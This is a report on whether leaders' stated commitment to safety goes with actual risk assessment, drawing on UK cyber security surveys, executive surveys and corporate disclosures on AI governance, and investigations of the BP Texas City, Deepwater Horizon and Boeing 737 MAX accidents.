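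Confounding by business size would explain little of any association between prioritising cyber security and assessing cyber risks across all businesses. According to DSIT, 81% of employers are micro businesses and 16% are small businesses, with 10 to 49 staff. Combined with the published percentages, these shares imply that about 27% of micro businesses and 41% of small ones assess their cyber risks, and that about 70% of micro businesses and 80% of small ones prioritise cyber security. If priority made no difference to assessment among businesses of the same size, about 31% of prioritising businesses would assess their risks, compared with about 28% of the others. Size can produce a difference of only two or three points because most businesses are in the smallest group. If the real difference were 15 points, something other than size would have to explain most of it.

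Ipsos also held 44 longer interviews, which aren't representative but illustrate how a firm's actions can differ from its stated priorities. A respondent at a small professional firm doubted that the managers thought about cyber security at all and said "they just want to tell clients we are secure". A respondent at a medium-sized wholesale or retail firm had pointed out that new customer-management software didn't support multi-factor authentication, but the firm adopted it anyway.

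### Changes from year to year

If endorsement and assessment were closely linked, one might expect them to rise and fall together. The table combines the latest figures with the 2024/2025 figures from DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025* (2025) and a 2023/2024 figure for board members from *Government publishes the 2025 Cyber Security Breaches Survey*, a commentary by the law firm Slaughter and May.

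| | 2023/2024 | 2024/2025 | 2025/2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment, all businesses | 31% | 29% | 30% |
| Risk assessment, small businesses | 41% | 48% | 41% |
| Board member responsible, all businesses | 30% | 27% | 31% |

The share of all businesses that gave cyber security a high priority was 72% in both of the last two years and not significantly different in 2023/2024. The rate of risk assessment changed most among small businesses, where it rose by seven points and then fell by seven. The priority their managers gave to cyber security didn't change significantly in the year of the fall.

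This is weak evidence that assessments can become less common while endorsement holds steady. Only about 240 small businesses answered the question about priority, too few to reveal a modest change in endorsement. The rise and fall in assessments may also be due to sampling, since Ipsos interviews a new sample each year and may have reached an unusually careful group of small firms in 2024/2025. Other precautions rose and fell in the same way. The share of small businesses with a formal cyber security policy went from 51% to 59% and back to 52%, and the share with a continuity plan that covers cyber security went from 44% to 53% and back to 44%.

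Board responsibility for cyber security has changed more over the longer term. The share of businesses with a board member responsible for it fell from 38% in 2021 to 27% in 2024/2025, although managers still called cyber security a high priority. Slaughter and May suggest that boards may have come to see cyber security as a matter for all of their members, so the fall does not necessarily show weaker commitment. In 2025/2026 the share rose to 31%, a statistically significant increase, but the share of businesses that assess their risks barely moved.

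There was a similar mismatch among charities. The share that gave cyber security a high priority fell from 68% to 60% in a year, mainly because of a drop among charities with incomes below £100,000. The share that assessed their cyber risks went from 29% to 27%, which is within the margin of error. These national figures don't track individual organisations, so they can't show whether the charities that stopped giving cyber security a high priority were the ones that had been assessing their risks.

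### Measuring the association directly

DSIT publishes tables that break down the answers by type of organisation, size of business and charity income. Measuring the association would require breaking down the answers on risk assessment by how high a priority managers give cyber security instead. A researcher with access to the UK Data Service's *Cyber Security Breaches Survey, 2025*, the archived dataset for the 2024/2025 survey, could do this in an afternoon.

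The result would be fairly imprecise because only half of the businesses answer both questions. After weighting, half of the 2025/2026 sample has an effective size of about 680 interviews, so the difference in assessment rates between prioritising and other businesses would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. That is small enough to detect a strong association, and pooling three years of data would reduce the margin to between 4 and 5 points. Even then, the result couldn't show whether priority or assessment came first.

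A survey that returns to the same organisations is better suited to that question. The UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026) did this annually from 2021 to 2025, in five waves covering medium and large businesses and charities with incomes above £1 million. For the fifth wave, Ipsos interviewed 521 businesses and 273 charities. The researchers also combined the waves to compare the first and second interviews of about 1,250 organisations.

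The ratio for each security practice is the rate at which organisations took it up between the two interviews, divided by the rate at which others gave it up. For example, 31% began adhering to at least one of three security standards and 20% stopped, a ratio of about 1.5. A ratio below 1 means that the rate of giving up the practice was higher than the rate of taking it up.

For frequent board discussion of cyber security, the ratio was 2.1 among large businesses and 0.8 among charities. Although charities' boards were losing interest, charities were more likely than businesses to have a risk register that covered cyber security (78% compared with 64%), and they also did better on registers over time. A risk register lists identified risks, which is close to the first step of a risk assessment. But charities differ from businesses in many ways, and within each group, the organisations whose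 boards discuss cyber security often could still be the ones that keep registers.

Harmful incidents may also be a common cause of board attention and risk assessment. In the survey, organisations that had suffered one before their first interview tended to improve their security practices by the second, while those that had not showed no clear trend. An attack may frighten the board and also prompt the IT department to assess the risks, even if the board never asks it to. Attacks on other companies can have some of the same effect. In an interview for the Breaches Survey, a respondent at a medium-sized business said the chief executive had begun asking a lot of questions after a widely reported case.

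The main limit of this survey is that the researchers compared changes only by organisations' type, size and earlier experience of incidents. To find out whether board involvement predicts risk assessment, they would need to group organisations by how often their boards were discussing cyber security at the time of the first interview, and compare how many in each group had begun to assess their risks by the second.

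Its findings also don't carry over to smaller firms. In the fourth wave, the UK government found that businesses were more likely to have a board member responsible for cyber risk than in any earlier wave. But in the same year, the Breaches Survey recorded the low of 27% among businesses of all sizes.

### Cyber security and AI

In 2025/2026, Ipsos asked about artificial intelligence for the first time. It found that 21% of businesses had adopted some AI tools, 4% were adopting them and 6% were actively considering it. Of this combined 31%, 24% said they had "specific cyber security practices or processes in place to manage the risks" of using AI, which is about 7% of all businesses. Among charities, 25% were using, adopting or considering AI, and 27% of those had such practices.

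The 24% is an average across firms that use AI and firms that are only considering it, which have less reason to have prepared. But even if every "yes" came from a firm that had already adopted AI, only about 35% of adopters would have reported such practices.

A further 38% of the businesses asked had no such practices but said they "may" introduce them within a year. DSIT describes these businesses as planning to do so, which is stronger than the answer they chose. Another 31% had no plans to introduce them.

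The question covers only the security risks of AI, so it wouldn't capture the risk of a chatbot giving customers wrong information about refunds. It is also about managing risks, which a firm can do without assessing them, for example by banning staff from pasting customer data into a chatbot. Ipsos didn't ask how high a priority these risks were for senior managers, so the survey has no measure of endorsement to compare with the 24%.

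## Do companies that use AI assess the risks their leaders call important?

Executives give very different answers about how their companies handle AI risk, mainly because survey firms ask them different questions. Public documents allow a closer comparison. Of nearly 3,000 companies, 44% publish an AI strategy and 28% report any assessment of AI's impact. Companies that report a policy on human oversight of AI report such assessments almost three times as often as the others, though probably partly because some companies publish more about AI in general.

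### What executives tell survey firms

Consulting and accounting firms run most of the surveys on this subject. PwC's *Are companies thinking systematically about AI risk?* (2026) takes one result from the firm's 29th survey of chief executives. EY's *AI adoption outpaces governance as risk awareness among the C-suite remains low* (2025) reports what chief executives and other chief officers told the firm in the spring of 2025. EY's *How can responsible AI bridge the gap between investment and impact?* reports a second wave of the same survey. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) draws on the firm's survey of people who deal with AI governance, risk or investment. For the remaining survey, *Executive Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Opportunities and Risks*, Beasley, Branson and Pagach polled executives on behalf of North Carolina State University and AICPA-CIMA, an accountants'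 association.

| Survey | Who answered | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PwC, 29th CEO survey | Chief executives | Companies that have formalised their approach to AI risk | 51% |
| EY, first wave, March and April 2025 | 975 C-suite leaders in 21 countries, at organisations with revenue above $1 billion | Areas with strong controls, such as accountability, compliance and security | 3 of 9 on average |
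| EY, second wave | 975 C-suite leaders | Measures for communicating AI principles, carrying them out and overseeing them | 7 of 10 on average |
| McKinsey, December 2025 and January 2026 | People with responsibility or expertise at about 500 organisations | Organisations at level 3 or above, out of 4, for AI governance | About 30% |
| Beasley and colleagues, autumn 2025 | 1,735 executives in eight regions | AI is a top-ten or major risk | 46% |
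| | | AI risks are a focus of executives or the board | 30% |

None of these figures measures how many companies have listed specific AI risks, estimated them and compared them with a limit. PwC's figure seems closest, but it may include companies that have only adopted a policy.

In McKinsey's survey, 74% of respondents called inaccurate output highly relevant to their organisation, and 72% said the same of cyber security. For nearly every risk, more organisations considered it relevant than were actively reducing it, and the difference was especially large for intellectual property infringement and personal privacy. These figures don't show whether organisations assessed the risks. An organisation that bought a filter without studying a risk would count as reducing it, but one that studied the risk and found it acceptable would not.

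McKinsey also found that organisations with a clear owner for responsible AI scored an average of 2.6 for maturity, compared with 1.8 for those without one. Appointing an owner is one of the more demanding forms of endorsement, so this is some evidence that demanding endorsement goes with better practice. However, the comparison is partly circular, because governance is one of the five things McKinsey scores and appointing an owner is part of governance. Research on workplace safety often has the same problem. The scores also measure overall maturity, so the 0.8-point difference may have little to do with risk assessment.

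The university survey measures concern about AI risks and leaders' attention to them. In it, 46% of organisations regard AI as a major risk and 30% report that their executives or board focus on AI risks, so at least 16% see a major risk that their leaders don't focus on. Most of this gap comes from organisations that AI has affected less. Among the 453 respondents who said generative AI was mostly or extensively affecting their business model, 69% regarded AI as a major risk and 65% reported that leaders focused on it. Subtracting these respondents from the totals leaves about 38% and 18% for everyone else.

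Exposure to AI could therefore cause both endorsement of safety and risk assessment, much as dangerous work does in mining. Of the heavily affected organisations, 51% also said they were prepared for AI regulation, compared with about a quarter of the whole sample.

An older survey is better suited to measuring the association between leadership support and risk assessment. For *Responsible AI in the Global Context*, Reuel, Connolly and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,000 executives in February and March 2024 for Stanford University and the consulting firm Accenture. They treated leadership support, risk identification and risk assessment as separate components, and defined risk assessment as evaluating the likelihood and potential impact of the identified risks. Tabulating leadership support against risk assessment would show whether the surveyed companies with leadership support were more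 likely to assess risks.

The sample would bias the answer, though. Reuel and colleagues targeted companies that had identified specific AI risks or expected AI regulation within five years, which leaves out many companies whose leaders don't care about AI risks and that haven't assessed any. Excluding them lowers the odds ratio, so the survey could show a weak association even if the association among all companies were strong. Companies' use of AI has also changed a great deal since early 2024.

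### Why EY found both a wide gap and almost none

The two EY surveys seem to contradict each other. The second divides responsible AI into three stages: communicating principles, carrying them out through controls and training, and overseeing them through committees and independent audits. It found that adoption fell by only "a couple of percentage points" on average from one stage to the next, which would mean that companies nearly always act on their principles. But in the first survey, most companies had principles, while the average company had strong controls in only three of nine areas.

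The difference in wording can explain the contradiction. Both surveys had 975 C-suite respondents, but in the first they judged how good their companies' controls were, and in the second they reported whether their companies had adopted certain measures. An executive whose company has published its principles, trained its staff and set up a committee can report three measures and still think the controls are weak. Companies may also have improved between the surveys, though the average would have had to rise from 33% of the areas in the first to 70% of the measures in the second.

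In EY's first survey, about a third of companies probably had strong controls in any given area of its framework, as 33% did for fairness and bias, and far fewer had them in all nine. EY's best-known figure from that survey is that only a third of companies have the proper protocols for all the facets of the framework. But companies had strong controls in three areas on average, so if a third of them had strong controls in all nine, the other two-thirds would have had none.

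The average drop in the second survey is small, but differences between individual measures are also larger than it suggests. Among technology, media and telecommunications companies, 80% share their AI principles publicly and 72% have independent assessments of their AI governance and controls. In other industries, the figures are 71% and 61%. These figures imply that between 65% and 90% of the technology, media and telecommunications companies that share their principles publicly also have such assessments, compared with between 45% and 86% in other industries.

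But these assessments cover governance and control practices. An auditor can confirm that a retailer has a committee, a policy and a sign-off procedure without finding out how often its chatbot gives customers the wrong refund deadline. So the survey that appears to show almost no gap between what leaders say and what companies assess doesn't measure whether companies assess specific risks.

The results also depend on who answers, though less than on the wording. In EY's first survey, 18% of chief executives said their organisation had strong controls for fairness and bias, against a C-suite average of 33%. For compliance with regulations, 14% of chief executives were satisfied, against 29% of their colleagues. A survey of chief executives alone should therefore produce lower figures. PwC surveyed only chief executives and still got 51%, which suggests that "formalised" is an easier standard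 to meet than "strong".

Sectors in EY's second survey differ by about 10 points, much less than the 37-point gap between the survey's two averages. Company size probably matters more in surveys that include small firms, such as the British cyber survey, where the figure for AI security practices is 24%.

The surveys also differ widely on how common harm from AI is. In EY's second survey, 99% of companies reported financial losses from AI-related risks, while McKinsey found that about 8% of organisations had experienced an AI-related incident. EY's list of harms includes damage to sustainability goals, which 55% of companies reported but few people would call an incident. A percentage from any one of these surveys is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what question was asked.

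### Whether executives overstate their controls

PwC, EY, McKinsey and Accenture all sell advice on AI governance. Findings that most companies are unprepared, or that well-governed companies earn more, help them sell it. PwC, for example, suggests that many companies may see little return from AI because they lack a formal approach to risk, and it recommends a responsible AI framework. EY calls responsible AI a "performance lever". The answers may still be true, but these firms choose the questions and decide which results to publicise.

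EY also asked executives to match five AI-related risks with the appropriate controls, and only 12% got all five right. Chief information officers and chief technology officers did best, with about a quarter getting all five, compared with 11% of chief risk officers and 6% of chief executives. An executive who can't tell which control fits which risk can't reliably report whether the company's controls are adequate. The controls may still be in place, though, because specialists install and run them.

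Some executives also admit that they can't check whether staff follow their AI policies. About a third of companies prohibit staff from building their own AI agents with simple software tools, and 12% of those told EY that they can't tell whether staff do it anyway. Among companies that allow this, 60% have a formal framework for the whole organisation, and half have high visibility into what employees are building.

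The difference between chief executives' ratings and their colleagues' may be another sign of overstatement, because the colleagues often run the controls they are rating and so have a reason to rate them well. But chief executives may know less about controls that work. EY's results don't show which group is right.

On average, 38% of chief executives expressed concern about responsible AI issues, compared with 23% to 28% of people in other roles. So the group most concerned about AI risk claimed the fewest strong controls. The respondents work at different companies, so this isn't evidence that concern leads to weaker controls. A worried executive may judge the same controls more harshly. If so, a survey that asks the same person about concern and controls can make the association between them look weaker than it is.

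### What the largest companies acknowledge in public

Public documents avoid some of these problems because anyone can check them. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) examined what 200 of the world's largest companies have published about AI risks. Most of the researchers work at MIT's FutureTech research group. They took the 100 largest listed companies by market value in December 2025 and drew another 100 at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000.

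The researchers gathered 539 documents, including an annual report from every company, and searched them for 165 terms related to AI and its risks. A language model then compared each matching passage with a standard list of 24 AI risks. The researchers counted a risk as acknowledged if the company recognised that the risk exists or is relevant, even if it described no response. A person reviewed all the evidence before deciding whether a company had acknowledged a given risk. The researchers also emailed companies to invite corrections, and 16 of the 173 that received the email responded.

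Of the 100 largest companies, 32% didn't acknowledge any AI risk. Saeri and colleagues estimate that 62% of the largest 1,000 didn't (95% confidence interval 54% to 70%). In this estimate, each of the 100 randomly sampled companies represents nine, so the 62% implies that only about 35 companies in the sample acknowledged any risk, compared with 68 of the 100 largest. The largest companies therefore differ from the rest here too. They acknowledged an average of 2.9 risks, compared with an estimated 1.1 among the largest 1,000.

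Five of the 24 risks accounted for more than half of all the companies' acknowledgements, and several risks that experts consider very severe hardly appeared. The last column of the table comes from a companion study in which 272 experts on AI risk judged how much harm each risk could cause between 2025 and 2030.

| Risk | Acknowledged by the 100 largest | Estimate for the largest 1,000 | Among the five that experts judged most severe |
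|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% | 19% | No |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% | 16% | Yes |
| Fraud and scams | 29% | 11% | No |
| Loss of privacy | 26% | 12% | No |
| Devaluation of human creativity | 25% | 11% | No |
| False information | 16% | 9% | Yes |
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or self-replication | 4% | 0.4% | Yes |
| Competitive dynamics (racing to deploy AI at the expense of safety) | 0% | 1% | Yes |
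| Power centralisation (among those who control advanced AI) | 0% | 0% | Yes |

Across the whole list, Saeri and colleagues found no correlation between how severe a risk is and how many companies acknowledge it. The rank correlation was −0.16, with a confidence interval from −0.54 to 0.28. The estimate is imprecise because the list contains so few risks. A strong positive relation is unlikely, but a weak relation in either direction is possible.

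Exposure to a risk had a clearer effect on whether companies acknowledged it. The experts rated each sector's vulnerability to each risk on a five-point scale, and for each extra point, companies were 7.4 percentage points more likely to acknowledge the risk. But companies in sectors rated extremely vulnerable to a risk still did not acknowledge it 77% of the time. Acknowledgement had no apparent relation to how responsible the experts considered that type of company for addressing the risk.

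Thirteen of the 100 largest companies, including Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba, develop general-purpose AI. They acknowledged an average of 8.1 risks each, more than other companies did. Eleven of the thirteen acknowledged discrimination, but only two acknowledged misalignment, which means AI systems acting against human goals or values. None of the other 87 companies acknowledged misalignment.

The 15% may understate what these developers have written. Saeri and colleagues wanted to study corporate governance, so they excluded the documents that developers publish with individual models to report their tests, and developers may well discuss misalignment in those documents. The sample also includes only listed companies, so it leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which both publish policies on severe risks, called frontier safety frameworks.

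Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design. Some companies in the sample also fund MIT FutureTech or its AI Risk Initiative. Saeri and colleagues say none of these funders influenced the results. They have published their data and code, so other researchers can check the coding.

### Why acknowledging a risk is less than assessing it

Acknowledging a risk is at most part of risk identification, the first step of a risk assessment. If the furniture retailer with the chatbot wrote in its annual report that AI tools can produce inaccurate information, it would count as having acknowledged the risk of false information, even if nobody there knew about the old help pages.

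A company can acknowledge a risk without discussing its own systems. Saeri and colleagues illustrate their method with a passage published in 2024, in which the chipmaker Intel explains that language models learn from internet data that can contain social biases, and that people can manipulate the models into writing phishing emails. The researchers' language model coded the passage as acknowledging discrimination and fraud, although both statements are about generative AI in general rather than Intel's products.

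Even deciding whether a passage acknowledges any AI risk is difficult. When two people judged this independently, their agreement ranged from 0.43 to 0.72, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The language model agreed with people somewhat better than they agreed with each other, at 0.64 to 0.88.

Some companies acknowledge risks because the law requires it. American annual reports must include a section on risk factors, and a company's lawyers have good reason to list anything that could later lead to a lawsuit. Such a list can protect the company from investors' claims without affecting how anyone there uses AI.

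A company can also assess a risk thoroughly and say nothing about it in public, for example to avoid helping competitors or inviting criticism. The 32% therefore isn't an estimate of how many of the largest companies have failed to assess their AI risks. Saeri and colleagues stress that they measured disclosure, and they think their method probably underestimates how much companies do to manage risk.

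Companies' accounts of their safeguards add little information about whether they assess risks. Of the 100 largest companies, 71 reported taking some action against AI risks, so at least three reported safeguards without acknowledging any AI risk. The researchers had planned to match each safeguard to a risk but gave up because companies rarely described their safeguards in enough detail. Readers of these documents often can't tell which risk a safeguard addresses or whether it is sufficient.

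### Published principles and impact assessments

Two datasets record both what companies say about responsible AI and whether they report assessing its effects. The smaller covers 200 major technology companies. The World Benchmarking Alliance, which ranks companies on their social and environmental conduct, reports in *Tech sector progress on AI accountability threatens to stall* that 77 of the 200 had published AI principles and 24 explained how they govern AI internally. None showed proof of comprehensive human rights impact assessments covering the AI systems it develops, buys or uses. These assessments examine how a company's products and operations could harm people's rights.

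The 77 companies with principles endorse responsible AI, but none of them demonstrated, at least on this test, that they assess its risks. This result can't show whether principles predict assessment, because the rate is also zero among the 123 companies without principles.

The test is strict enough that a company would fail it if it studied only one risky product in depth, or if it examined all its systems but kept the results private. According to the World Benchmarking Alliance, the only assessment that comes close to meeting the criteria is one Microsoft commissioned of technology it licenses to law enforcement agencies. Other companies said they had done suitable assessments but rarely disclosed which systems they covered, which groups could suffer or what they found. The Alliance repeated these findings in *AI governance at a crossroads* (July 2026). A more lenient test would show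 differences between companies, and perhaps a link between their principles and their assessments.

Public AI principles have meanwhile become much more common. According to the investor network PRI, 33 companies in the benchmark had them in 2021, 52 in 2023 and 71 in 2024. When the Alliance counted 77, more than twice the 2021 number, there was still no company that could show a comprehensive assessment.

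The larger dataset, from Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), uses a broader definition of assessment. It covers 2,972 companies in 11 sectors. Researchers used a language model to read the companies' public documents and record only what they clearly stated. Analysts checked at least 10% of the sample, and companies could correct or add to their entries.

Of these companies, 43.7% said they had an AI strategy or guidelines, 40% reported that their board or a committee oversees AI, and 28% reported at least one impact assessment. The most common type was the data protection impact assessment, which examines risks to people's personal data and was reported by 18%. Some of these are compulsory, such as those British employers must carry out before secretly monitoring their staff. Only 7% of companies reported a human rights impact assessment and 5% an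 ethical one. The report also presents the 7% as a share of the companies that do some assessment, which would make it about 2% of all companies.

As in the cyber survey, the totals give only a range for the overlap. Between 0% and 64% of the companies with an AI strategy also report an impact assessment, as do between 0% and 70% of those with board or committee oversight. At least 460 companies publish a strategy without reporting any assessment, though they may carry out assessments in private. Thomson Reuters overlooks this possibility when its summary of the findings says that 72% of companies "conduct no AI impact assessments". The original report says only that these companies don't report any.

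Executives report more AI oversight in surveys than these documents show. EY found that 74% of technology, media and telecommunications companies and 61% of others had a committee to oversee their AI principles. In the Foundation's dataset, only 50.8% of companies worth $50 billion or more and 30% of those worth less than $2 billion report a dedicated body for overseeing AI. Some companies no doubt have committees they haven't disclosed, but some of the difference could come from executives overstating what exists.

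The report also contains enough information to directly measure the association between having an impact assessment and having a policy to ensure that a person oversees AI systems. Of all companies, 12.4% have such a policy, compared with 28.7% of the 836 companies with any impact assessment. Subtraction gives the figures for companies without an assessment.

| | Report an impact assessment | Report none | Total |
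|---|---|---|---|
| Report a human-oversight policy | 240 | 129 | 369 |
| Don't report one | 596 | 2,007 | 2,603 |
| Total | 836 | 2,136 | 2,972 |

About 65% of companies with such a policy report an impact assessment, compared with 23% of the others, an odds ratio of about 6. For an investor choosing between two companies, the policy is a much more useful sign than anything in the executive surveys. However, about a third of companies with the policy don't report an assessment.

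A written policy on human oversight requires more of a company than a statement that AI safety matters, so the result fits the idea that more demanding endorsements predict risk assessment better. But the Foundation and UNESCO didn't publish the same breakdown for less demanding endorsements, so the two kinds can't be compared.

Company size probably explains some of the association, because larger companies tend to report more of everything, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. For size alone to produce the 65%, most companies with oversight policies would have to be in size groups where about two-thirds of companies report assessments, with or without a policy. That rate would be very high, given that only about half of even the largest companies report a dedicated oversight body.

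Differences in how much companies publish are a more serious problem. A company that issues a long report on responsible AI will probably mention both its oversight policy and its assessments, while one that does the same things but publishes nothing will appear to do neither. This effect could be strong. In the same dataset, about 27% of companies with an AI strategy say they follow a recognised AI governance framework, such as the EU's AI Act. Since only 13% of all companies say so, the rate among companies without a strategy must be about 2%. Some companies without a published strategy presumably follow a framework too, but they may have no document in which to say so.

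The Foundation could reduce this problem by comparing only companies that publish a similar amount about AI. It also has the entries on board and committee oversight, which is closer to executive endorsement than an oversight policy is. It could tabulate those entries against impact assessments in the same way.

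## What do accidents at companies with safety-minded leaders show?

Leaders can care about safety while nobody in the company properly assesses the hazard that later kills people. This happened at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, and BP made risky decisions without formal assessment before the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010. Accident investigators can trace how a company overlooked a hazard because they obtain emails, audits and maintenance records that surveys don't collect. But they mostly study companies that have had an accident, so they can't tell how often companies with safety-minded leaders overlook such hazards.

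### BP's Texas City refinery

On 23 March 2005, operators restarting a unit at the refinery pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for over three hours without letting any out. The tower overflowed into a drum whose stack was open to the air. Liquid shot out of the stack and formed a vapour cloud, which exploded. The explosion killed 15 people, all in or near office trailers close to the drum, and injured 180.

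Two bodies reported on BP in 2007. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) investigated the causes of the explosion, holding 370 interviews and reviewing over 30,000 documents. On the CSB's recommendation, BP also set up the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) to examine safety management at all five of its American refineries. It is known as the Baker Panel after its chairman, former Secretary of State James Baker.

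BP's stated goal of "no accidents, no harm to people, and no harm to the environment" was one of its 18 "group values". In 2000, after accidents at BP's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland, the chief executive, John Browne, published a letter in the company magazine asking all employees to take safety seriously. But the Baker Panel found few statements by him on process safety, which concerns fires, explosions and leaks, whereas personal safety covers accidents such as falls and vehicle collisions. The panel believed that the refineries would probably have done better if Browne had led on process safety as he did on climate change. This is an informed judgement that nobody can test.

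The manager of the Texas City refinery did more than make general statements about safety. In late 2004 he had consultants survey 1,080 employees to find the "brutal facts" about it. That November, the refinery's leaders showed supervisors a slide headed "Texas City is not a safe place to work", along with photographs of the 23 workers killed there since 1974. When his superiors in London proposed a 25% budget cut for 2005, he argued against it but recovered less than half of the money. The consultants said his commitment was strong but that a lack of resources undermined it.

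His endorsement required him to admit failures and argue with his superiors. The refinery's safety plan for 2005, dated eight days before the explosion, included a warning that the site would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months", but that warning didn't identify what would cause the death.

### How injury rates misled BP

BP judged safety mainly by its personal injury rate, the number of recordable injuries a year per 100 full-time workers. The rate counted a death the same as an injury. In July 2004, two months after a contractor died in a fall, the Texas City refinery reported its "best ever" rate to BP's head of refining and marketing. Executives considered intervening further at the refinery but decided against it because the injury rate had improved. Six days before the explosion, the refinery's manager told supervisors that safety performance in 2005 "may be the best ever".

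Other figures were getting worse, including the number of leaks and other losses of containment at Texas City, which rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. BP tracked this number but didn't use it to manage the refinery. The US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, made a similar mistake by concentrating its inspections on sites with high injury rates, which drew attention away from rarer but catastrophic accidents.

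A refinery's injury rate is a poor guide to its risk of an explosion because the two have different causes. A refinery can reduce falls by enforcing rules on harnesses and ladders without anyone checking whether a drum is large enough. Falls are also frequent enough for managers to see improvement within a year, but a refinery can go decades without a major explosion and still be dangerous.

BP's bonuses may have made this worse. The share of process safety tasks that the refinery completed on time fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004. The manager responsible for process safety said it had fallen since BP removed the measure from its bonus formula in 2003. The refinery also faced budget pressure and reorganisations in those years, so the bonus change may not explain the whole fall.

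### The hazards that BP didn't assess

Federal rules required the refinery to analyse the hazards of its processes, and it had analysed this unit several times. The CSB found that these analyses and BP's other reviews had failed to cover the events that led to the deaths.

| Hazard | Assessment that should have covered it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Liquid overfills the tower | Process hazard analysis of the unit | Neither the first analysis nor the later updates identified a release from overfilling |
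| The drum can't hold the liquid | Study of the relief valves and their pipes, due before the first hazard analysis in 1993 | Still incomplete in March 2005 |
| An explosion hits occupied trailers | Safety review before staff placed each trailer | Nine of the ten trailers in the area had no review |
| A major accident anywhere on the site | Site-wide study of major accident risks in 2003 | The top 80 risks included neither this unit nor drums of this kind |

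These omissions also weakened the refinery's safeguards. Because the hazard analysis omitted overfilling, the refinery didn't treat the tower's level instruments as critical or give them priority for maintenance. On the day of the explosion, the level indicator showed the liquid falling while the tower was overfilling, and a high-level alarm failed to sound. In 2002, engineers had considered connecting the drum to a flare, which burns off escaping vapour safely, but rejected the option because the study of the relief valves wasn't up to date.

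The refinery already had evidence of the hazard. In more than three-quarters of the unit's startups over the previous five years, the liquid had risen above the range the level instrument could measure. Nobody reported these episodes, and managers didn't review the computer records that showed them. The drum's stack had also released flammable material eight times, but BP investigated only two as safety incidents.

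Staff completed the required form for the tenth trailer, but the CSB found that nobody had carried out a significant hazard analysis of the location. The procedure required further analysis of any trailer within 350 feet of a process unit, and some trailers were as close as 121 feet to the drum.

Executives in London had general warnings too. A March 2004 review of 35 internal audits found that risk assessment across BP was "often incomplete" and that business units didn't understand or address major hazards. The head of refining and marketing responded by telling managers to check vehicle safety and compliance with BP's safety rules, which mostly covered activities such as lifting and working at heights. His response didn't require anyone to complete a missing assessment.

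The Baker Panel found that all five refineries had active programmes for analysing process hazards, but it concluded that BP's system didn't ensure that the refineries identified hazards adequately or analysed them rigorously. A survey asking whether each refinery assessed its risks would have missed most of these problems, because each could truthfully have said that it did.

### Deepwater Horizon

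Tony Hayward, who succeeded Browne in 2007, promised to focus "like a laser" on safe and reliable operations. By then, BP had also made more expensive commitments in response to Texas City, creating a new organisation to monitor safety in its refining and marketing business and announcing plans to increase funding and hiring at its American refineries. The Baker Panel said such measures, taken at face value, represented a major commitment. But it had examined only refineries, so it couldn't say how BP assessed risk in deepwater drilling.

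On 20 April 2010, oil and gas burst from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico, and explosions on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people. The president appointed a National Commission to investigate. In a passage from its report in Mother Jones (2011), the commission attributed most of the mistakes to a failure of management at BP, the rig's owner Transocean and the cement contractor Halliburton. It thought better management would almost certainly have prevented the blowout by helping the people involved identify, evaluate and communicate the risks.

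A separate federal investigation looked at specific decisions. *Gulf Oil Spill Reports* (2011) quotes its finding that BP made decisions that saved time or money without a formal risk assessment. The investigators also found that several choices contradicted BP's own drilling guidance, which told staff to keep risk as low as reasonably practical. BP had:

- used too few centralizers, which hold the steel casing in the middle of the hole so that cement can spread evenly around it
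- skipped an evaluation of whether the cement had sealed the well
- skipped a full "bottoms-up" circulation, which brings fluid from the bottom of the well to the surface, where the crew can check it for gas.

The same investigation listed other decisions that added risk, according to the think tank CNAS (2011). BP relied on a single cement barrier, placed the casing where oil and gas were more likely to enter the well, and chose to install a device to lock the casing in place as part of its procedure for temporarily closing the well.

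According to Facing South's *Spill panel* (2010), the well design that BP chose saved at least three days, and the alternative would have cost $7 million to $10 million more. The commission's deputy chief counsel said that the design was not a problem in itself but required more attention, so choosing it was not necessarily reckless. BP could have given it that attention through a formal assessment of what could go wrong with the design and what extra checks it needed.

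BP's staff did think about risk informally. Four days before the blowout, after BP had decided to use fewer centralizers than Halliburton recommended, an employee wrote in an email, "who cares, it's done, end of story, will probably be fine". "Probably" is a rough estimate of likelihood, but the remark leaves out how bad the outcome could be and what level of risk BP would accept, both of which a risk assessment would have to cover.

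BP had a promise from its chief executive and written guidance on keeping risk low, but neither led to a formal assessment of these decisions. Researchers call this decoupling, which means adopting a policy without the practice it describes. The investigations don't show whether BP formally assessed similar decisions at its other wells, so Macondo may have been typical of the company or an exception.

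### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing carried out a hazard assessment of MCAS, the software involved in two 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. MCAS automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. It relied on a single sensor, which was faulty in both crashes.

*After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, blames the Boeing 737 MAX crashes on faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its management and weak oversight by the Federal Aviation Administration. The committee's majority staff wrote the report, so it may not represent the views of both parties.

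One of Boeing's wrong assumptions was that pilots could overcome any MCAS malfunction, although most of them knew little about the system, according to Business Jet Traveler's summary of the report. The assumption mattered because engineers judge the severity of a failure partly by whether the crew can recover from it, and a more severe rating calls for a safer design. If pilots can reliably correct the fault in time, relying on one sensor looks much less dangerous.

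Boeing had evidence against the assumption. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* describes a November 2012 email about simulator tests that Boeing used to help justify its hazard rating. In at least one session, Boeing's pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake. According to CBS News, a test pilot found the result "catastrophic", and Boeing noted this outcome in six internal reports over several years. Boeing didn't tell the FAA or its customers, and FAA rules didn't require it to do so.

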